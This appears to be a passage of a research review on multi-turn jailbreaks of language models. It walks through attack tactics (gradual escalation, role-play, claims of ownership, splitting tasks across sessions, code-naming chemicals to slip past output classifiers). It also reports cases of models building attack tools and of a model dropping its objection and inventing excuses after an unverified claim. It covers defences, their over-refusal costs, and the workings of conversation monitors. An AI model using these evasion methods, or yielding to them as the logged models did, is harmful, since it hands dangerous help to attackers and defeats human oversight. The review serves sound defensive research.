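In a study published in June 2026, Ko and Geiping examined attractor states, which are stable patterns of behaviour that conversations settle into whatever the topic. They had language models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics.

When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping measured this from the text of the replies, not from activations. They scored how well each model's endings stood apart from those of its nearest neighbour:

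$$S(A) = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of model A's endings from their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between A's endings and B's. Every model scored above 1, which they take as evidence of separate regions. But $d^2(A,B)$ equals $W(A) + W(B)$ plus the squared distance between the two centres, so the score is above 1 even if the regions overlap completely. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower.

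Other checks give better support. Repeated runs of the same set-up ended in similar regions, and the models still separated when they discussed a topic without taking sides. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

The best-known attractor is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025. Ko and Geiping report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic, nearly wordless messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it received, which would let a conversation escalate without anyone planning it. These findings suggest that part of the drift in a long conversation comes from the model rather than the user, though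 they don't measure harmful compliance.

### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in ChatGPT: its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

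The statement doesn't mention personas. Persona drift could explain the weakness, but so could the model's tendency to continue from its earlier replies.

A week after the statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards for sensitive conversations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

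*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes new training to recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short, temporary notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to later ones. In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

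OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after these changes. A rate can rise by 50% only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, so the suicide and self-harm tests of May 2026 were probably much harder than those behind the 95% figure. OpenAI says it designed the May 2026 tests around challenging cases. The improvement may well be real, but without the starting rates nobody outside the company can tell how often the safeguards still fail late in a conversation.

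## Multi-turn tests of deployed models

OpenAI's figures for long conversations come from its own tests. Outside researchers have run multi-turn attacks on many companies' models, and their results give a better idea of how often safeguards fail. The cause of these failures is harder to establish, because a longer conversation also gives an attacker more chances.

### Scale's human jailbreaks

By 2024, several new defences had cut the success rate of automated single-message attacks to below 10%. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested similar defences against people who could send as many messages as they liked.

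The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. They gave experienced red teamers 30 minutes each to get a full answer to one of 240 harmful requests, using only a chat window. If the first person got a partial answer, a second started again from scratch. A third tried if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then checked the successes that reviewers approved.

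The paper's main result is an attack success rate above 70% against defences for which single-digit rates had been reported. No attack had succeeded against Cygnet, a hardened version of Llama-3-8B, in its developers' own tests, but the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. On three other hardened versions of the same model, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks, even though the combined rate counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

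The successful conversations became a public dataset of 537 jailbreaks containing 2,912 messages, or about five per jailbreak. Li, Han and colleagues left out the models' replies and the most sensitive jailbreaks, and researchers have to apply for access.

On the 240 requests, 91.6% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. The red teamers labelled each jailbreak with its main tactic, and the paper names three that worked against all four defences: disguising the request, approaching it through turns that each look harmless, and asking directly. Fictional framing falls under another tactic, which the paper doesn't single out. These results are some evidence for gradual escalation, but much weaker evidence for role-play.

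Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing their results one-to-one with those of automated attacks. People cost far more, and a limit on minutes is not comparable to a limit on computing steps. The study also changed both the attacker and the number of messages, since people wrote several and the software wrote one. Crescendo would have been a useful automated comparison, but its code wasn't yet public.

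### Cisco's comparison of closed models

Scale attacked hardened versions of one small model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI sell. Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells security products and stands to gain if buyers conclude that models need extra protection.

Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives success rates for ten of the models.

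| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

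The other five, three more Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, have multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 13.5%. With about 466 attacks per model, rates this low have a margin of error of roughly three points either way, which is too large to rank the models with the lowest rates reliably.

The median multi-turn rate was only 16.2%, but Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning came fairly close to the "collapse" under repeated pressure that the report's subtitle attributes to closed frontier models. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found higher rates, with a maximum of 92.8% on Mistral Large-2, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

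Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns than on single prompts. This would be very odd if both tests used the same requests, because the first message of a conversation is already one try. A more likely explanation is that the two sets of attacks differ in subject and style. The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the Nova models may be particularly weak in those areas. GPT-5.4's ninefold rise may also partly reflect the change of requests. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal.

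They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would normally have. Chang told Help Net Security (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*) that these layers reduce the risk but don't remove it. The rates are therefore better evidence about the models' training than about what a user of a particular chatbot could achieve.

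In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks on Grok succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it. Single-turn success also fell, from 34.2% to 24.0%. Help Net Security reported that reasoning cut the multi-turn rate roughly in half, but Infosecurity Magazine wrote, contrary to Cisco's figures, that it made the model much more vulnerable. Perhaps working through a request before answering gives a model more opportunity to detect where the conversation is heading. But this is one model, and 43.5% was still the third-highest multi-turn rate in the study.

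Conley and Chang also broke the multi-turn results down by strategy. Across all 15 models, 29.9% of attacks using role-play and persona adoption succeeded, the highest rate of the five strategies. Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest rate, at 20.0%. If Cisco divided its attacks about evenly among the strategies, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The study does not establish that roles matter more than escalation, because one strategy's attacks may have been better written and the role-play conversations were not also tested with the role removed. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning also account for about two-fifths of all the successes, so the averages depend heavily on them. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 points apart, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

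*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cisco researchers also obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

### More turns or more attempts

A sceptic could accept all of these figures and still deny that conversation weakens refusals, since extra attempts raise the success rate by themselves. With an 18% chance per independent attempt, at least one of five succeeds with probability

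$$1 - (1 - 0.18)^5 \approx 0.63$$

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time over five turns, and attributes the difference to feedback and gradual escalation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the difference.

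The formula also fits several of Cisco's results. Five attempts at the single-turn rate would give 22% for GPT-5.2, 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88% for Grok without reasoning, all within two points of the multi-turn rates Cisco measured. But the formula gives 88% for Nova 2 Lite, where Cisco measured 7.9%, and 13% for GPT-5.4, where Cisco measured 24.7%. Five is also an arbitrary number of attempts, so the close matches may be a coincidence.

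A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every request has the same chance of success. If a model instead always answered 18% of requests and never answered the rest, five attempts would succeed on 18% of requests, the same as one attempt. Real models fall between these two cases, so the formula gives the most that independent repetition could achieve.

Repetition can fall well short of that maximum. In the 2026 survey's foot-in-the-door test on GPT-4o, ten independent attempts could have succeeded on 72% of the requests, but repeating each request within one conversation, with the refusals left in the history, succeeded on only 18%.

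Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) also tested several models released in 2026 in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They ran X-Teaming, the attack in which several models plan together, for five turns on each of 159 harmful requests, and continued for five more turns when an attack failed. The third column of the table shows what the total would be if the extra turns succeeded on the remaining requests at the same rate as the first five had on the whole set.

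| Model | After five turns | Expected after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 25.7% | 22.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 27.9% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 71.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.9% | 89.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 96.2% | 90.6% |

The extra turns always raised the success rate, but by less than a fresh start on equally easy requests would have. Requests that still haven't succeeded after five turns are probably harder than average, and the failed conversation may also make later attempts less likely to work. An attacker therefore can't keep multiplying the success rate just by continuing the conversation.

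The table also gives a rough comparison of current models. The four 2026 models at the top resisted much better than the two older ones at the bottom, although Gemini 3.8 Flash still complied with nearly half of the requests within five turns.

### Attacks with fewer chances

If additional attempts explained everything, restricting them should weaken every attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their comparison of five multi-turn methods. They first ran each method close to its original settings, with up to 50 messages per request. They then allowed at most ten, with no restarts and no more than three retries per turn. They also rescored the replies, counting a success only if three different judge models agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

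| Method | Original judge, up to 50 messages | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

The choice of judge affected measured success rates at least as much as the number of messages did. Chain of Attack and foot-in-the-door had the two highest rates under their own judges, but they lost most of their apparent successes when three judges had to agree. Some of the more alarming multi-turn figures therefore come from lenient scoring rather than from persistence or escalation.

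With the judges unchanged, the smaller limit reduced ActorBreaker's successes by more than half, Chain of Attack's by nearly half and X-Teaming's by a third. All three can restart, backtrack or change approach when a conversation stalls, so the objection about repeated attempts applies quite well to them.

It applies less well to Crescendo, which lost almost nothing. That suggests Crescendo's gradual approach has an effect that repetition alone doesn't, unless it rarely needed more than ten messages anyway. But Crescendo also benefits from repetition. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly restarted the whole conversation, and its success rose over the first few runs.

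*MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single adversarial messages for the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt in each format. The conversations exposed more failures. This is evidence against the objection, but the single messages were written using a different method, so the conversations may have worked better because of their wording.

### Whether the attack needs the conversation

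Another version of the objection is that the conversation helps the attacker find words that work but isn't needed once the attacker has them. Good evidence supports this. *M2S* condensed Scale's human jailbreaks into single messages, which succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model. The single messages succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations.

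The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original conversations because Scale's dataset contains only the attackers' side. Anyone who replays a conversation on another model has to send follow-ups that the red teamer wrote in response to different replies, which a person attacking the new model directly would have adjusted. Even so, the condensed versions show that these attacks often don't depend on the model having already agreed to anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since putting the whole conversation into one user message hardly changed their classifier's results.

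Wei and colleagues found that many multi-turn attacks contain more messages than necessary. They removed the earliest messages from successful attacks and reran the rest, with the model generating new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to make the same progress, including 51% for 111 successful five-turn attacks.

Wei and colleagues looked for the shortest version of each attack that worked, and because replies vary from run to run, some short versions may have succeeded by luck. They acknowledge that the removed messages may also have helped the attacker discover the later ones. But if every turn weakened the model's resistance a little, and resistance depended on the whole sequence, removing half of the messages should usually have made the attack fail.

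This is hard to reconcile with the STAR results, where discarding the early scenes reduced compliance. But Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how much compliance fell across conversations, while Wei and colleagues searched each conversation for a shorter version that still worked. A role-play may also depend on its opening more than other attacks do, because the opening establishes who the characters are.

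How much a defender gains from limiting retries depends on which version of the objection is correct. If attacks succeed through repeated attempts, a limit should help. If the conversation mainly helps attackers find effective wording, a limit would slow the search but wouldn't stop someone from reusing that wording in a new chat.

### Prompt logs from real attackers

Laboratory attacks may not resemble what criminals do. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Cisco's Talos threat researchers, is based on prompt logs that AI coding tools left on attackers' computers.

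Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target systems, which models often accepted without proof. Other attackers described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Attackers also divided harmful projects into small tasks across several sessions and files, which the 2026 survey treats as one of its four families of multi-turn attack.

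Roles played a smaller part. Talos briefly mentions some successful attempts to condition a model with a persona or with blanket permission in advance. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a toolkit that gave more than a dozen AI agents different roles so that none had the full goal. Those roles were meant to divide the work, not to immerse a model in a character.

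The claims of ownership are closer to the apparently legitimate reasons that STAR's roles supplied for a request. These claims worked without giving the model a character to play. This fits the suggestion that some role-play attacks succeed largely because of the excuse, though the logs aren't enough to determine how much it contributes.

In one case, an attacker with little programming knowledge asked for tools to stress-test a home network, and the model built them. As the conversation went on, it became clear that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model objected more and more strongly. The longer history contained evidence of what the attacker was doing, which made the model more cautious, but by then it had already supplied the basic tools.

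In another conversation, by contrast, a model described a bulk-email plan as "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. It withdrew its objection when the user claimed that the recipients were former users of the service, and even invented an explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim. The model changed its position after this one unverified statement, without any gradual increase in the severity of the request.

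Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection". The logs may overstate the problem, because attackers who gave up after a refusal would leave less behind. Talos gives no success rates for the methods. Careful attackers may also delete their logs. The sample comes mainly from coding tools, so it provides little evidence about people who use chatbots to produce violent or hateful text, who might use fictional role-play more often.

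When one model refused, an attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task without any persuasion.

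## Training models to refuse across many turns

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *X-Teaming* that most public data for safety training consists of single requests. It contains few examples of a model cooperating for six turns and refusing on the seventh. Several groups have tried to fill this gap with new training data or methods. Their models resist multi-turn attacks better, but they usually also refuse harmless requests more often.

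### How far single-request training carries over

One explanation for the weakness is mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. *AMT-X* (2026) takes this idea from earlier work on jailbreaks. Ordinary training text teaches a model to continue long stories, so it can follow a twenty-turn role-play even if it was never trained to refuse inside one.

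Another explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a finding that *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if a reply opens cooperatively, the rest is close to what the model would have written without safety training. When every reply so far in a conversation has opened cooperatively, the next one is likely to do so too.

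*X-Boundary*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), shows how much training on single requests carries over to multi-turn attacks (this is a different group from the one that studied the Assistant Axis). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breakers, a method explained below, on single harmful requests and then on single requests plus multi-turn dialogues. In RedQueen, one of the test attacks, the user claims to be preventing the harm. The last column gives over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, measured on prompts that only sound dangerous.

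| Training data | ActorAttack succeeds | RedQueen succeeds | Crescendo succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 1.7% |
| Single requests | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Single requests and dialogues | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 34.0% |

Training on single requests more than halved the success of RedQueen and Crescendo but did little against ActorAttack. Training on multi-turn dialogues helped against all three attacks, but over-refusal rose fivefold. The dialogues came from SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 conversations that ActorAttack's creators released, so only the RedQueen and Crescendo results test whether the gain extends to unfamiliar attacks.

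### Fine-tuning on conversations that end in refusal

The simplest remedy is to add the missing multi-turn examples to the model's training data. Rahman and colleagues ran their X-Teaming attack on 10,000 harmful requests and collected 30,000 conversations, averaging about five turns. Where the attack had worked, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals, and they released the resulting dataset as XGuard-Train.

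They then fine-tuned two small models on general chat data, alone or mixed with one of the safety sets. They used 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, X-Teaming | Llama-3.1-8B, ActorAttack | Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming | Qwen2.5-7B, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 77.4% | 8.8% |
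| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 40.9% | 18.2% |

On both Llama and Qwen, each safety training set worked best against the attack used to produce it. XGuard-Train also protected Llama quite well against ActorAttack but hardly helped Qwen, and SafeMTData gave Qwen almost no protection from X-Teaming.

The 22.6% also depends on how many plans and turns the attacker is allowed. With more plans and up to ten turns, X-Teaming succeeded against the same Llama model 52.2% of the time. Rahman and colleagues give no rate for the untrained model under that setting, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

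The protection can be narrow. When Llama-3-8B, an older model, was trained on SafeMTData, ActorAttack succeeded against it 21.4% of the time, but X-Teaming succeeded 91.8% of the time, slightly more often than against the version without that training (85.5%). However, Rahman and colleagues had used the trained model to choose X-Teaming's settings, so the attack was tuned to that model.

Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. Qwen's accuracy on school math problems fell from 70% to 63% after fine-tuning on XGuard-Train and to 33% after fine-tuning on SafeMTData, while Llama's barely changed.

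The way XGuard-Train was built limits what a model can learn from it about role-play. Refusals replaced the harmful replies, so a model trained on it probably sees few conversations in which it has already given something harmful and then stops. If an attacker gets past the point of refusal, the model may therefore face a situation it rarely saw in training. The personas in the attack plans are also cover stories for the user, such as a film director researching a plot. Training on them is useful against false excuses, but it doesn't give the model practice at refusing while playing a character itself.

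### Preference training over whole conversations

Fine-tuning on refusals shows a model only what it should have written. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it what to avoid, by training on pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same conversation, which can be any length.

The methods differ mainly in where the preference pairs come from. *MUSE* (2025) introduces MUSE-D, which explores many branches of an attack. According to *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), MUSE-D takes pairs from risky turns in the middle of a conversation as well as from successful endings. A model trained this way should learn to change course before the final request. In *MUSE*, attacks were generated against Llama-3-8B, and then Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained with the method. The paper reports that attack success was 24% lower than with ordinary DPO in the best case.

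MTSA rewrites a jailbroken turn safely, continues the conversation from there, and favors rewrites that lead to safer conversations later. In principle, this suits defending against escalation well, since a reply can be harmless by itself and still make the next request easier.

Ma and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. Their model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. In one version the reward is

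$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the last decision is correct and a reply follows it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers know which conversations they built from harmful requests, so a simple rule can check the model's decision without a judge model. Without the condition about the reply, the model could get a full score by writing only "refuse". A second version uses a judge model and adds a third option, which is to redirect the user safely.

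The written decision seems to produce most of the safety gain. When Ma and colleagues removed it but kept the assessment, Llama became less safe on human-written jailbreaks than before any of this training.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on a model's activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start with a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, including ordinary conversations. For each harmful text $x$, the training minimises

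$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x),\ \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x))\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original model and the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were $(3, 4)$ and training moves them to $(4, -3)$, the cosine is 0 and there is nothing left to correct. For harmless texts, a second term penalises any change:

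$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x) \rVert$$

After circuit-breaker training, a model that begins to write something harmful loses the activations it needs to continue, and produces a refusal or nonsense. For Llama-3-8B, which already refused most direct requests, Zou and colleagues left the user's request out of the harmful examples and kept only the harmful answer. They wanted the circuit breaker to respond to the answer, whatever prompt had produced it.

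The average success rate of direct requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Refusals of harmless messages rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations.

Outside researchers have tested circuit breakers more than any other method here, and the results are much less impressive. Scale's red teamers jailbroke Cygnet, a model built partly on this technique, on most requests. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate by directly altering the numbers that represent the input. That attack requires full access to the model, so it is weak evidence of what a chat user could do.

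The Crescendo test by Bullwinkel and colleagues is more relevant. Circuit breakers helped only a little overall, but their effect varied widely across the ten harmful goals. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another. With at most 20 attacks per goal, the rise could easily be due to chance.

This result also counts against shallow refusals as a full explanation of multi-turn jailbreaks. One of the attacks Zou and colleagues tested writes the beginning of a compliant reply for the model, which is where a shallow refusal should fail. Circuit breakers cut that attack's success rate from 84.9% to 3.3%. Crescendo still worked against them about half the time, so it must exploit something else as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the conversation keeps the model's activations close to those of harmless text, in which case circuit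 breakers have little to act on.

When Lu and colleagues included multi-turn dialogues in the harmful training set, circuit breakers reduced ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 16.5% and Crescendo's from 34% to 10%. But average over-refusal across four tests rose from about 9% to 35%.

X-Boundary adds a training term that pushes the activations for refusals away from those for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what a drug does to the body. In its developers' tests, it was about as safe as circuit breakers against multi-turn attacks, with an average over-refusal rate of about 15%. Simply adding more harmless examples let more attacks succeed.

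X-Boundary also did better on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama. It cut ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 77.5%. Fine-tuning on refusals cut it to 44.5%, but the model then refused 58.4% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from 0.4%.

### An outside comparison

Ma and colleagues trained two models with each of these methods except XGuard-Train, which they left out because its main contribution is a dataset. They used the same conversations for every method, which makes their study a useful check on claims by the methods' inventors. The table shows the share of safe replies to Scale's human jailbreaks and the share of refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts, which only look dangerous.

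| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, safe | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.1% | 14.0% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 46.7% | 10.4% | 53.6% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 47.1% | 10.8% | 70.9% | 38.4% |
| MUSE-D | 45.3% | 8.4% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| X-Boundary | 52.0% | 16.8% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 58.5% | 20.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
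| ShallowDefend, judge | 71.1% | 21.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

No method is best on every model and measure. The preference methods did worse than plain fine-tuning on Llama but much better on Qwen. MTSA did well on Qwen, but over-refusal rose to more than five times its original level. Ma and colleagues had to change the settings of the rival methods for Qwen, so some of the weaker results may reflect poor tuning.

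Despite its reputation for sparing harmless requests, X-Boundary raised refusals on XSB, a harder over-refusal test, from 30.0% to 50.3% for Llama and from 15.6% to 49.1% for Qwen. Since every method in this comparison used the same data, X-Boundary may have lacked the specially chosen harmless questions used in its original training.

ShallowDefend has the best safety scores, but Ma and colleagues developed the method and ran the comparison themselves, and nobody else appears to have tested it yet. I would not call the loss of helpfulness modest, as they do, because refusals of harmless XSTest prompts double on Llama and, with the rule-based reward, nearly quadruple on Qwen.

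The human jailbreaks were harder for these models than the automated attacks. On Llama, X-Boundary gave safe replies to 97.9% of automated attacks built from the same source of harmful requests as its training data, and to 52.0% of the human ones. Even the human jailbreaks were partly familiar, because two of the five kinds of attack in the training data came from Scale's paper. Ma and colleagues also replayed fixed scripts, so an attacker who adapts would probably do better.

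### Harmless fiction and refusals in character

None of these studies measured over-refusal in role-play. XSTest and similar test sets consist of single prompts, usually harmless questions with an alarming word in them, so they can't show whether a trained model still writes a convincing murderer after ten turns of a crime story.

Training models to refuse across many turns probably makes them refuse some harmless role-play too. If nearly every long, tense conversation in the training data ends in refusal, a model can score well by treating length and tension as signs of harm. Ma and colleagues guard against this by matching their harmless conversations to the harmful ones in form and number of turns. A similar dataset for fiction would pair role-plays that have the same characters and the same rising tension, with only one in each pair ending in a request for something dangerous. The refusal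 rate on the harmless role-plays would directly measure over-refusal.

The harmful half could show whether the model refuses without abandoning the scene. Liao and colleagues' in-character refusals suggest this is possible. Ma and colleagues' separate decision step might also help, because after deciding to refuse, the model could still phrase the refusal in character. They haven't tested this on role-play.

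Circuit breakers are poorly suited to refusing a request within a role-play. When the model in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study received a direct request to promote self-harm, its reply broke down into repeated words and symbols. Such a reply may be acceptable as a last resort, but it ends the story. Preference training would be easier to adapt. The preferred reply could be a refusal in the character's voice, and the rejected replies could be the harmful answer and a flat safety notice.

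## Monitoring whole conversations

Safety training changes the model itself, while a monitor is separate software that reads the conversation and can stop the model's replies. The monitor plays no character and has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with, so a long scene may weaken it less than it weakens the model. How well it works depends first on how much of the conversation it reads.

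### What a single message leaves out

Suppose a user and a model have spent eleven turns writing a thriller about a chemist, and the user now asks for the last scene again, slower and with quantities. A filter that checks only this message has no basis for flagging it, because the same request could be about a baking scene. A filter that checks only the reply should catch plain instructions, but may miss them if the characters agreed on code names for the ingredients several turns earlier.

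A monitor that reads the history and the reply together can connect the code names with what they stand for. It can also compare the latest request with the first one, a comparison that an attacker avoids by taking small steps. The history helps harmless users too, because it may show that the quantities really are for a cake. The main drawback is that the monitor needs more computing power to process the extra text.

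### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that checks the two sides of a conversation separately. One classifier checks the input before the model answers. Another checks the reply as the model writes it, without reading the user's side. After each token, this second classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

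The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies for each category, and the researchers translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added automatically generated multi-turn attacks to the training data.

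They then paid people to try to jailbreak a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their methods included role-play and gradual escalation. None of the 113 reports the participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

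But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A monitor that refuses so much could block most attacks without being good at distinguishing them from ordinary requests.

An updated version, trained only on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This often-quoted increase was not statistically significant, and it applies only to the chemical weapons version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the wider set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

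Attackers had a better chance in a week-long public test in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same system, 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got past all eight, and one of them used a single strategy on all of them, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak. Role-play was among the most successful strategies, so it can still work against an outside monitor. However, participants often set up the role in the system prompt, which people using an ordinary chat window usually can't do.

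### Reading the reply in context

Later attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question through harmless text, or had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The reply then looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the instructions.

These disguises make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

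Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the input and then rereads it together with the reply as the model writes it. This takes about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, so they added a first stage that needs less. In the final version, that stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

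A conversation that turns harmful only near the end makes such a probe difficult to train. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token. If two exchanges open identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position $t$ by

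$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's harm score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Take an exchange with just two positions, an opening that scores −2 and an ending that scores 3. The opening gets a weight of 0.7% and the ending 99.3%, so the probe pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless.

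The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
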